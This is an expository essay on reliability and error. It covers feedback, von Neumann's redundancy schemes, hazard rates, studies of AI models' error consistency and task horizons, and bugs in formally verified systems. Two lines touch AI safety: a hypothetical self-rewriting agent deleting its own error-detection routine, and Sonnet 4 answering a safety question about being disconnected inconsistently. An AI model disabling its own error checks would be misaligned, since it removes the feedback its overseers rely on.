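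Small errors are useful when they warn of large ones. An animal becomes thirsty long before it dies of dehydration, so it has time to find water. Feedback doesn't help if there is no warning, or if the damage happens before the response can take effect.

Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It needs 1.05 metres to stop. If its camera detects a kerb 3 metres away, the robot stops in time. If fog reduces the detection distance to 0.8 metres, it goes over the edge. At half the speed, it needs only 0.34 metres and could stop in time even in the fog.

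Slowing down can keep a mistake correctable, but some actions can't be undone at any speed. A robot that gives a parcel to the wrong person may learn of the mistake only after the person has left. In the anvil problem, the agent's first error destroys it, so it can't learn from the error. An agent that can rewrite its own program might delete the routine that detects its errors, and would then get no feedback about that change or any later one.

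In such cases, the agent has to respond to the threat before the harm occurs. Ashby gives the example of a mouse that runs for its hole when the cat approaches, without waiting to feel the cat's claws. But this requires prediction again, because the mouse must recognise a cat. Errors in an agent's model are therefore most dangerous when the agent has to choose an irreversible action before it can observe the result.

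### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Feedback also requires working hardware, which an embedded agent can't take for granted. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann studied whether a machine could be more reliable than its parts. He designed machines from a component with three inputs that outputs whatever value at least two of them carry.

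Suppose three copies of a machine each give the wrong answer independently with probability *η*, and a voter takes the majority. If the voter never fails, the result is wrong when at least two copies are wrong, which happens with probability 3*η*² − 2*η*³. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

The voter is also a component, and it reverses its output with some probability *ε*. The chance of a wrong result is then:

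> *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

If the voter errs 0.1% of the time, the result is wrong about 0.13% of the time. As long as the voter's error rate *ε* is below one half, the result's error rate can't be less than *ε*, even if the copies are perfect. A machine that gives its answer through a single component is therefore no more reliable than that component. Adding another layer of voters doesn't remove this limit, because that layer also ends in a voter.

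In a long calculation, the machine has to correct errors faster than it adds them. Suppose each component errs 0.41% of the time and each signal is wrong 2% of the time. A vote among three copies of a signal reduces its error to about 0.53%. The next step may then combine three different signals, and an error in any of them could spoil the result. The error rises to at most 3 × 0.53% plus another 0.41% for the component itself, which is 2% again. The cycle can repeat for any number of steps without the error growing.

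This construction fails if the components err more than about 0.73% of the time, because each step can then add more error than the vote removes. Von Neumann notes that voting several times per step would relax this limit. But if a three-input voter errs at least one sixth of the time, repeated voting makes the signal no better than a coin toss.

Later researchers proved limits for other components. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) credits Hajek and Weller, as well as Evans and Schulman, with a sharp threshold for components with an odd number of inputs. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) settles the two-input case for formulas, which are circuits where each component's output goes to only one other component. The same paper cites Pippenger's result that formulas whose components have up to three inputs can't compute every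 function reliably if each component fails independently at least a third of the time.

With voting at every step, each additional step in a computation roughly triples the number of components. Von Neumann calculates that a computation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, slightly more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

Multiplexing, which needs fewer components than von Neumann's other method, replaces every wire with a bundle of wires. If at least 93% of the wires carry a pulse, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% do, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each computing stage, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and combines them to bring the bundle closer to full agreement. For example, perfect majority voters would reduce the share of wrong wires from 20% to about 10%, then 3%, then 0.3%. *Reliable computation by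 large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes this alternation of computing and correcting as the hallmark of von Neumann's construction, which later work follows.

With components that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in two or three out of ten billion. Von Neumann considers a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. To average one error every eight hours, it would need about 14,000 wires in each bundle. Making the bundles 25% larger would make errors another 1,600 times rarer. He thought this was impractical with the technology of 1952, but larger bundles can make the error probability as small as desired without any improvement in the components.

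If the components err more than about 1.07% of the time, the risk of malfunction in this design stays above some fixed positive number, however large the bundles are. Engineers can avoid this error floor by using better components or another design.

Multiplexing avoids the limit set by the last component only if the answer stays spread over many wires. If the whole bundle leads to a single brake, the robot can't stop more reliably than that brake works. Suppose the robot has ten small brakes that each fail 1% of the time, and any six can stop it. If the brakes fail independently, the chance that too few work is about one in 40 million. The robot would still slide on an icy pavement, even if all ten brakes worked.

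Gács (1986) explains that a machine must also actively maintain its stored information, because that information decays during a computation wherever the machine keeps it. Reliable computing with unreliable parts therefore requires many parts to work in parallel.

### Failures that the copies share

The calculations above assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that all three copies share a tenth of their failures, so they are all wrong at the same time in 0.1% of cases. The vote can't correct these shared failures, and their rate alone is more than three times the total failure rate for independent copies with a perfect voter.

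| System | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|
| One copy | 1% |
| Three independent copies, perfect voter | 0.03% |
| Three independent copies, voter errs 0.1% of the time | 0.13% |
| Three copies that share a tenth of their failures, perfect voter | 0.12% |
| Nine copies that share a tenth of their failures, perfect voter | 0.10% |

Going from three copies to nine removes nearly all of the remaining independent failures but none of the shared ones. To improve the system further, engineers have to find out why the copies fail together.

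Von Neumann warned that when a machine feeds signals back into the components they came from, errors may become correlated and even persist. This is why his design shuffles the wires. He also called it unrealistic to assume that each component has the same constant probability of failure, because this probability may vary with the component's inputs, history and surroundings.

Copies of one program also share its design errors. Three computers running the same program can outvote a flipped bit in one of them, but voting can't correct an error they all make, such as mistaking a glass door for an open path. Using different programs helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and researchers have tested how much the mistakes of different AI models overlap.

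Common-cause failures are hard to rule out because all copies of a system are part of the same world. But giving each copy its own battery removes one shared cause, and putting the copies in separate buildings removes others. A company could run copies of its route planner in three different cities, so that no single fire or power cut could stop them all. It can't separate the computers on board one robot in this way, so a lorry could crush them all at once. Being part of the world therefore explains why copies share some causes of failure, but it doesn't imply a minimum rate at which they must fail together.

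### The chance of ever failing

In the depot example, a tiny error rate still made at least one error likely over a million queries. If each step carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A risk of one in a million per step gives a 63% chance of failure over a million steps. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a risk per step of about one in a hundred million.

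Richard Peto observed that a blue whale has a thousand times as many cells as a human and lives longer, but doesn't get cancer at a thousand times the human rate (Hamilton, 2026). The risk per cell must therefore be much lower in whales. Likewise, a system can have more parts and run for longer without becoming more likely to fail, but only if the risk from each part falls enough.

If the risk per step stays constant, failure is certain in the long run. But the risk may fall as the system learns or as engineers improve it. Suppose the risk at step *t* is 0.01/*t*², so it is 1% at the first step, 0.25% at the second and 0.11% at the third. The risks over all steps add up to 0.01 × π²/6, or about 1.645%. The chance of ever failing can't exceed this sum, whether or not the steps are independent.

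If the risk is 0.01/*t* instead, it also approaches zero, but the sum of the risks grows without limit. When the steps are independent, this makes eventual failure certain.

| Risk at step *t* | Chance of failure within a million independent steps | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01/*t* | 13% | 100% |
| 0.01/*t*² | less than 1.65% | less than 1.65% |

A system that is certain to fail eventually can still take an extremely long time to do so. With a risk of 0.01/*t* at step *t*, the chance of failure reaches 50% only after about 7 × 10²⁹ steps. At one step per second, this would take more than a trillion times the current age of the universe. The system with a constant risk of one in a million per step would reach 50% in about eight days.

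Independence between failures makes voting more reliable, because a failure shared by the copies defeats the vote, but it raises a robot's risk of failing over its lifetime. Suppose one robot in a million leaves the factory with a fault that makes it fail at every step, and the others never fail. A robot picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at any given step, and its chance of ever failing is also one in a million, because all the failures happen to the same few robots. If every robot instead faced a new one-in-a-million risk at each step, its chance of having failed would grow with the number of steps.

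Statisticians use the hazard rate to avoid assuming independence. It is the chance that a system fails at a given step if it has survived until then. The faulty robots all fail at the first step, so the hazard rate is one in a million then and zero afterwards.

### How fast the risk has to fall

For a system to have a good chance of never failing, its hazard rates must have a finite sum. A rate of 0.01/*t*^1.1, which falls more slowly than 1/*t*², keeps the chance of ever failing below 11%, but a rate of 0.01/*t* doesn't, because its sum is infinite.

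METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, records how often they complete tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled human takes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate fitted METR's data on research-engineering tasks reasonably well. At a constant rate, an agent that completed half of all one-hour tasks would complete about a quarter of two-hour tasks.

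Hamilton then fitted a Weibull distribution, which is more flexible because it lets the hazard rate rise or fall over time. The rate fell for every AI model he examined. Ord accepted this correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The hazard rate at time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1), where *k* is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Doubling the length of a task therefore reduces the hazard rate at its end by about 24% for the agents and 35% for the humans. The table shows what this would mean for workers who each succeed at half of their ten-hour tasks.

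| Model of the hazard rate | Success on 1-hour tasks | On 10-hour tasks | On 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Humans (*k* = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

Hamilton suggests that humans may be better than AI agents at correcting their errors. But even the human hazard rate falls more slowly than 1/*t*, so if the pattern continued forever, both humans and AI agents would be certain to fail eventually.

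The data can't show whether it does continue. Ord notes that another model, the log-logistic, fits slightly better. Under that model, the longest tasks an agent would complete 99% of the time are twenty times as long as under the Weibull. Its hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is still too slow to avoid failure indefinitely.

A falling hazard rate also doesn't prove that agents become more careful as they work. Suppose an agent finds half of its tasks easy and half hard, with a constant hazard rate on each type. It fails most of the hard ones early, so the tasks it is still working on later are mostly easy, and the average hazard rate falls.

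To be unlikely ever to fail, an agent would have to learn quickly enough, among other things, and many learning guarantees are too weak to ensure this. Appel and Kosoy's bound allows regret to grow as √*T*, so the regret per round may fall only as 1/√*t*. If each unit of regret were a failure, the total number of failures could grow forever. The halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes in the earlier example, but a mistake bound protects an agent only if it can survive its mistakes.

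The agent would also have to limit its exposure to chance. If every road crossing carries a risk of at least one in a billion that no sensor or program can remove, and these risks are independent, then an agent that keeps crossing roads will eventually have an accident. Crossing less often only delays it. To avoid an accident, the agent must either make the risk per crossing keep falling or stop crossing roads after a finite number of trips. If it stops, its coverage drops to zero on any later delivery that requires a crossing.

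The machine would need more and more redundancy, but the amount would grow surprisingly slowly. In von Neumann's example, reducing the chance of malfunction tenfold takes about 1,160 more wires per bundle. For the risk to fall as 1/*t*², where *t* is the machine's age in steps, it would need about 2,300 more wires per bundle each time its age grew tenfold. It would add about 14,000 wires per bundle between step one million and step one trillion. This assumes that the components never get worse and always fail independently. A constant risk of a shared failure, such as an earthquake that destroys the whole machine, would make eventual failure certain however many wires it had.

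Finally, the agent would have to handle unfamiliar situations. If it keeps meeting new kinds of danger at a steady rate, it must keep getting better at recognising them before it does something irreversible.

Real systems don't have to last forever, so a low constant risk may be enough. Suppose forty robots work eight hours a day for ten years and each makes one decision per second. Together they make about 4.2 billion decisions. If one in a thousand is a mistake, that is 4.2 million mistakes. To keep the chance of an accident over the whole period at 1%, feedback and other safeguards can miss only about one mistake in 420 million.

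Three independent safeguards could achieve this if each missed only one mistake in 750. But if even one mistake in a million got past all three for a shared reason, the fleet would have about four accidents on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 98%.

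## Controlled experiments on AI models

Three safeguards protect the delivery robots only if they rarely miss the same mistakes. Researchers can measure how often an AI model repeats a mistake by asking it the same question many times. Taking a vote among the answers can remove errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that repeat.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the error of AI models into two parts:

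> error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer. Variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance.

Suppose a model is asked to repair a program, and its code passes a certain test in 70% of attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. They add up to 0.30, which is the failure rate. Incoherence is the variance's share of that total, 0.21/0.30, or 70%. With this scoring, incoherence is the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test the model has just failed. A model that fails the same tests on every attempt and passes all the others has an incoherence of zero.

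For multiple-choice questions, the main measure is a penalty of ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right option. If a model gives the right one of two options 90% in one attempt and 10% in another, its average penalty is 1.20. Averaging the two forecasts (strictly, their logarithms) gives 50%, which has a penalty of 0.69. This penalty is the bias term, and the remaining 0.51 is variance.

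Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were answering science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about how an AI should behave in safety-related situations, as well as fixing real software bugs from SWE-bench. In most experiments, the models made at least 30 attempts at each question. On GPQA and MMLU, the example questions in the prompt also changed between attempts, so some of the variance comes from changes in the prompt.

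On all of these tasks, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For safety questions with no single right answer, the researchers measured only how much the answers varied. Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each GPQA question and each SWE-bench bug into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were much less consistent, though about as accurate.

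A link between long reasoning and inconsistency doesn't prove that the reasoning causes the inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer on questions it would answer inconsistently anyway. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy rose, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

One experiment compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU, with questions grouped by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as models grew. On the hardest ones, bias fell faster than variance, so incoherence (the share of error due to variance) stayed level or rose, though this trend is noisy.

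Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise while total error falls. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance from 0.20 to 0.15, total error halves but incoherence rises from 40% to 60%. Total error was still falling at the largest sizes, so the experiment gives no evidence of an error floor.

Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in an artificial task. They trained transformers of several sizes to imitate a program that moves to the lowest point of a mathematical function in steps of fixed length. Each model received its position as a string of digits, predicted the next step and continued from the resulting position. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to carry out many steps consistently.

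The researchers conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. But their experiments used tasks with well-defined targets, so the models had little chance to learn a wrong goal in training. They worry that when developers specify a goal badly, the difference between that goal and what people wanted could account for most of the error that remains as models improve.

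The researchers also tested whether combining answers reduces error. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, enough for ten separate ensembles of 32 answers. Averaging the answers in an ensemble divided the variance by the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. For a model with a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.20, averaging 32 answers would cut the total error from 0.30 to about 0.106. Averaging more answers could never bring the error below 0.10, but better training could, by reducing the bias.

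Hägele and colleagues point out that ensembles are impractical for many actions in the world, since the agent usually can't restore an earlier state and try again. The delivery robot can't drive off a kerb 32 times and average the results, but it may be able to make the decision 32 times before it moves.

The calculations assume that irreducible noise is zero, so every question has a right answer and the answer key contains it. If the key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will appear biased.

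The experiments didn't test whether being part of the world causes error either. The exam questions didn't react to the models, and the models would have had the same bias and variance if they had run on a computer outside the universe. All of the models also date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

### Errors that belong to the data

In some datasets, irreducible noise is easy to calculate. Suppose a hospital's records list each patient's age group, temperature and type of cough, and whether a later test found pneumonia. If 100 patients have the same age group, temperature and type of cough, and 30 of them had pneumonia, any program that uses only those three details and gives all 100 the same answer must be wrong about at least 30. It makes the fewest errors by answering "no pneumonia".

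The same count for every set of identical entries gives a minimum error for the whole dataset:

> minimum error = patients outside the majority of their group ÷ all patients

If 80 out of 1,000 patients are outside the majority of their group, no program can be more than 92% accurate on these records. The same limit would apply to a larger model, or to one that wasn't part of the world.

As with the pet photographs, the minimum depends on the inputs, so adding chest X-rays to the records could lower it.

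But counting fails when the records are too detailed. If temperatures are recorded to a thousandth of a degree, hardly any two patients match, and the formula gives a minimum error close to zero. A program could memorise every record and score perfectly on those patients, but it would still make mistakes about new ones. To estimate the error on new patients, researchers have to assume something about how patients with similar but not identical records compare.

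### A million steps without an error

Voting can be very effective when every step has a known right answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *D* disks takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

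In earlier tests, language models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with more. Even a model that errs on one move in a thousand has a chance of about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ of getting 1,048,575 moves right in a row.

Meyerson and colleagues called the model separately for each move. Each call gave the model a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which were passed to the next call. The calls left out the rest of the history, so a long record of moves couldn't interfere with the model's answers. Its error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

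For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If the system requires a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability:

> 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The table shows the result for a model that errs once in a thousand answers, if its errors are independent.

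| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in a thousand | about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per move. This requires splitting the task finely. If each call had to produce many moves, two answers would agree only if every move matched, and the computation needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

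The researchers estimated that the open model gpt-oss-20B would be the cheapest way to reach the reliability they wanted, but the service that ran it was less dependable. They therefore used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning and the cheapest of the proprietary models. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The model's errors weren't completely independent. The full run contained some unusually difficult moves, including one that took 18 rounds to decide. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two runs never erred on the same move, but at one error per thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the trial could easily have missed a few such moves.

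To reduce shared errors, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. An unusually long answer was also a sign that something had gone wrong in Hägele and colleagues' experiments. When Meyerson and colleagues instead accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than they would have been if errors were independent.

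One perfect run is weak evidence for an error rate of one in a billion. On its own, it shows with 95% confidence only that voting leaves fewer than about three errors per million moves. At that rate, another attempt at the puzzle would succeed about 4% of the time.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt contained a strategy that works, so the model didn't have to find one. A player needs to know only the position of the disks, and the strategy gives one right move for each position, so the system could count votes by looking for identical answers. The researchers also knew the right moves, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and use it to choose how large a lead the winning answer needed. Unlike a street with pedestrians, the puzzle also doesn't change while the model votes.

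Voting makes errors more likely when the model usually makes the same mistake on a step. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right answer only 23% of the time. One such step would probably ruin a million-step task. Meyerson and colleagues warn that steps requiring creative ideas may involve uncertainty that can't be reduced. They also leave open whether all important problems can be split into small, easy steps.

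If a task can be split this way, the system can have a low lifetime probability of failure even though the model keeps making errors.

### Success on longer tasks

Most tasks don't come with a known right answer for each step, so METR's tests record only whether an agent completes the whole task. In Ord's original model, the risk of failure is constant per minute of human working time. An agent with an 80% chance of getting through each of three periods therefore has a 51% chance of getting through all three. So the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time, its 80% horizon, should be about a third of its 50% horizon. The exact ratio is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.322.

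The table compares this prediction with measurements on METR's original set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | 56 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise in the data. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than about three times. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was almost eleven times shorter. In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR attributed this to a flatter success curve.

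Opus 4.5 was much better at long tasks than its failures on short ones would suggest. An agent with a constant risk of failure per minute that completed 80% of 27-minute tasks would complete half of 84-minute tasks. Opus 4.5 completed half of tasks more than three times that length.

Hamilton's model, in which the hazard rate can fall over time, comes closer. Its predicted ratio is 0.322^(1/*k*). With a *k* of 0.6, typical of AI agents, the 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, and with the human value of 0.37 it would be about 14. The measured 27 minutes corresponds to a *k* of about 0.48. Ord had therefore expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human *k* than other agents. He was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to the other agents' values, and suspected noise.

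The noise is large. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original tasks. If the true figure were 110 minutes, a constant risk would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the measured 27.

### What repeated attempts add

Even a perfectly measured curve wouldn't show whether the risk falls during a task. Each task has only one length, so a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling risk.

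Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that on the type of curve METR fits, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about 0.09 times its 50% horizon. If that figure is accurate, the tasks can't all share a single constant risk, but each could still have its own constant risk.

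Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute, because both require two hours without failure at the same risk. This is true however much tasks vary in difficulty, as long as short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulties.

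If the risk of failure falls as the agent works, the second hour of a two-hour task is safer than the first, so the agent is more likely to complete the two-hour task once than a one-hour task twice. If the risk rises, the opposite is true.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published results. For the five strongest models on the original tasks, two successes at a one-hour task were typically about as likely as one success at a 79-minute task. That is well short of two hours, which suggests a rising risk. The newer set of tasks gives weaker evidence, and the effect is no longer statistically clear for any of the strongest models when Zhao includes only tasks that METR timed people doing. But no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk in any of the main analyses.

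A rising risk could mean that an agent's early mistakes cause later ones, or that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. To find out which, researchers would have to run agents several times on the same task cut to different lengths. Zhao's test also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, which researchers can't confirm from METR's data.

Whichever explanation is right, agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent, this would happen only about 60% of the time.

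Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length, and it fails one of them. If all failures were bad luck, a second attempt at that task would have a 50% chance of success. Zhao's estimates for the strongest models on the original tasks imply a chance of about 10%, so a vote among several attempts would remove few of these failures. Engineers would instead have to find out what the agents can't do and fix that.

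This doesn't fit easily with Hägele and colleagues' prediction that failures on long tasks will be inconsistent. But the two analyses used different tasks, and Hägele and colleagues measured length by how much a model reasoned or acted, not by how long a person would take.

### Newer measurements

Later tests have raised the horizons and narrowed their confidence intervals, which are still very wide. METR's newer set has 228 tasks instead of 170 and gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be about 103 minutes. METR measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty,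 ahead of the choice of curve.

Performance is harder to measure in stronger models because the tests have too few tasks they can't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

The length of task that the newest models can complete with 80% success depends heavily on the kind of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, as four hours. He contrasts this with records of AI companies using their own models, where the figure was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

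The comparison is rough, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and he notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. But the difference in success is plausible, since METR's original study found that agents struggled in messier settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to look for the relevant information themselves.

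None of these tests could detect a very low error floor. In its original study, METR couldn't confidently measure time horizons even at a 95% success rate. Hamilton believes the best systems still make occasional random errors on easy tasks, but he estimates that comparing failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. An agent that completed all 228 of METR's tasks could still have a failure rate of about 1.3% on similar tasks.

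## What formal proof has removed from software, and what it has left

Testing can't establish an error rate of zero, because a program may fail on an input that nobody tried. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, which is far too many to test, but a proof can cover them all.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written verified code, divides a verified program into the code that runs, the specification, and a proof that the code meets the specification. Another program checks every step of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an unreliable AI model wrote it.

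Such a proof can support the claim that no input causes an error, but only for errors that the specification rules out. It also relies on unproved assumptions, such as that the compiler translates the code faithfully, the operating system behaves as expected and the hardware works. Engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything they have to trust for the guarantee to hold, including the specification.

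### A correct proof and a crash

Verdi, a research system, keeps copies of the same data on several servers. When a server returns after a crash, the leading server has to send it the log entries it missed. A short function finds them. It receives the log, newest entry first, and the number of the last entry that the returning server has:

1. If the log is empty, return an empty list.
2. If the first entry is newer than the given number, return that entry, followed by the result of running this function on the rest of the log.
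3. Otherwise, return an empty list.

Suppose the specification requires the function to return every entry newer than the given number and nothing else. It does so for an empty log. Now suppose it does so for every log of *n* entries, and consider a log of *n* + 1. If the first entry is newer, the function keeps it and handles the other *n* correctly. If it isn't, the entries after it are older still, so the function is right to return an empty list. The function is therefore correct for logs of any length.

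Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, report that this function crashed the leading server. In step 2, the computer has to keep the current entry while it works through the rest, so each unfinished call takes up space in a limited area of memory called the stack. The stack overflowed when the returning server had missed more than 500,000 requests. Keeping several copies of the data didn't help, because the returning server could crash the others one after another.

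The proof is still correct, but it describes a mathematical function, which has no stack. A computer outside the universe with the same amount of memory would also have crashed.

### Random tests of C compilers

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, so a bug in the compiler can break a program that has no bugs of its own. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years searching for such bugs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct meaning. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and they suspected whichever was in the minority.

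The tests in "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" found more than 325 bugs, which the researchers reported to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

The compilers Yang and colleagues tested included CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. They found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in its front end, which reads the C code and was outside the proof. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of certain numbers. The next tool in the chain rejected the faulty instructions, so neither bug produced a wrong program.

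The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which optimise the code. At least 124 of the 281 bugs they reported in GCC and LLVM, the two compilers they tested most, were in those stages. CompCert's main developer then extended the verified part to include some of the rules that the front end had got wrong. By early 2011, the researchers had spent about six years of processor time testing the new development version and had found no wrong-code bugs.

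This is strong evidence that the proof removed a kind of error that every other compiler had. The evidence doesn't cover all of C, because Csmith's programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, among other things.

Ordinary testing and repair, without formal proof, also removed many errors. The share of Csmith's programs that LLVM mistranslated fell from about 0.2% in version 1.9 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. But LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found, so Csmith was likely to find fewer in later versions, and a different kind of test program might have revealed more.

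### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied Verdi and two other verified systems, IronFleet and Chapar, in which several servers cooperate by exchanging messages. They read the code, wrote test cases and simulated disk errors and lost or duplicated messages. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (code that connects the verified program to the network and disk) | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. |
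| Specification | 2 | A check for inconsistent data tested the wrong variable, so it could never fail. |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the program that searches for proofs crashed, another tool reported that the code was correct. |

Verdi's log function was verified, but its crash is one of the 11 because the stack limit came from the software that ran the function.

None of the bugs were in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree on their data, although the researchers specifically looked for them there. Protocols are notoriously difficult to implement. Over one year, users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each.

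Those 12 were about 2% of the 555 bugs in the sample. Most of the others were in data storage and management tools, many of which the verified prototypes didn't have. A proof can therefore eliminate a whole class of errors and still leave most of a system's potential bugs in place. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems had many more features and users, and the researchers found the bugs in different ways.

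In a mailing-list discussion titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques. He asks which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. The two studies show which errors proofs removed, but not whether the same effort spent on testing would have removed more.

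### Can engineers specify the boundary too?

Engineers can often extend a proof to cover something it had assumed. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. An old message could arrive twice and overwrite newer data. A proof that allowed for duplicates would have exposed the problem. IronFleet's developers had already proved that their messages would fit within the network's size limit. Fonseca and colleagues found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components.

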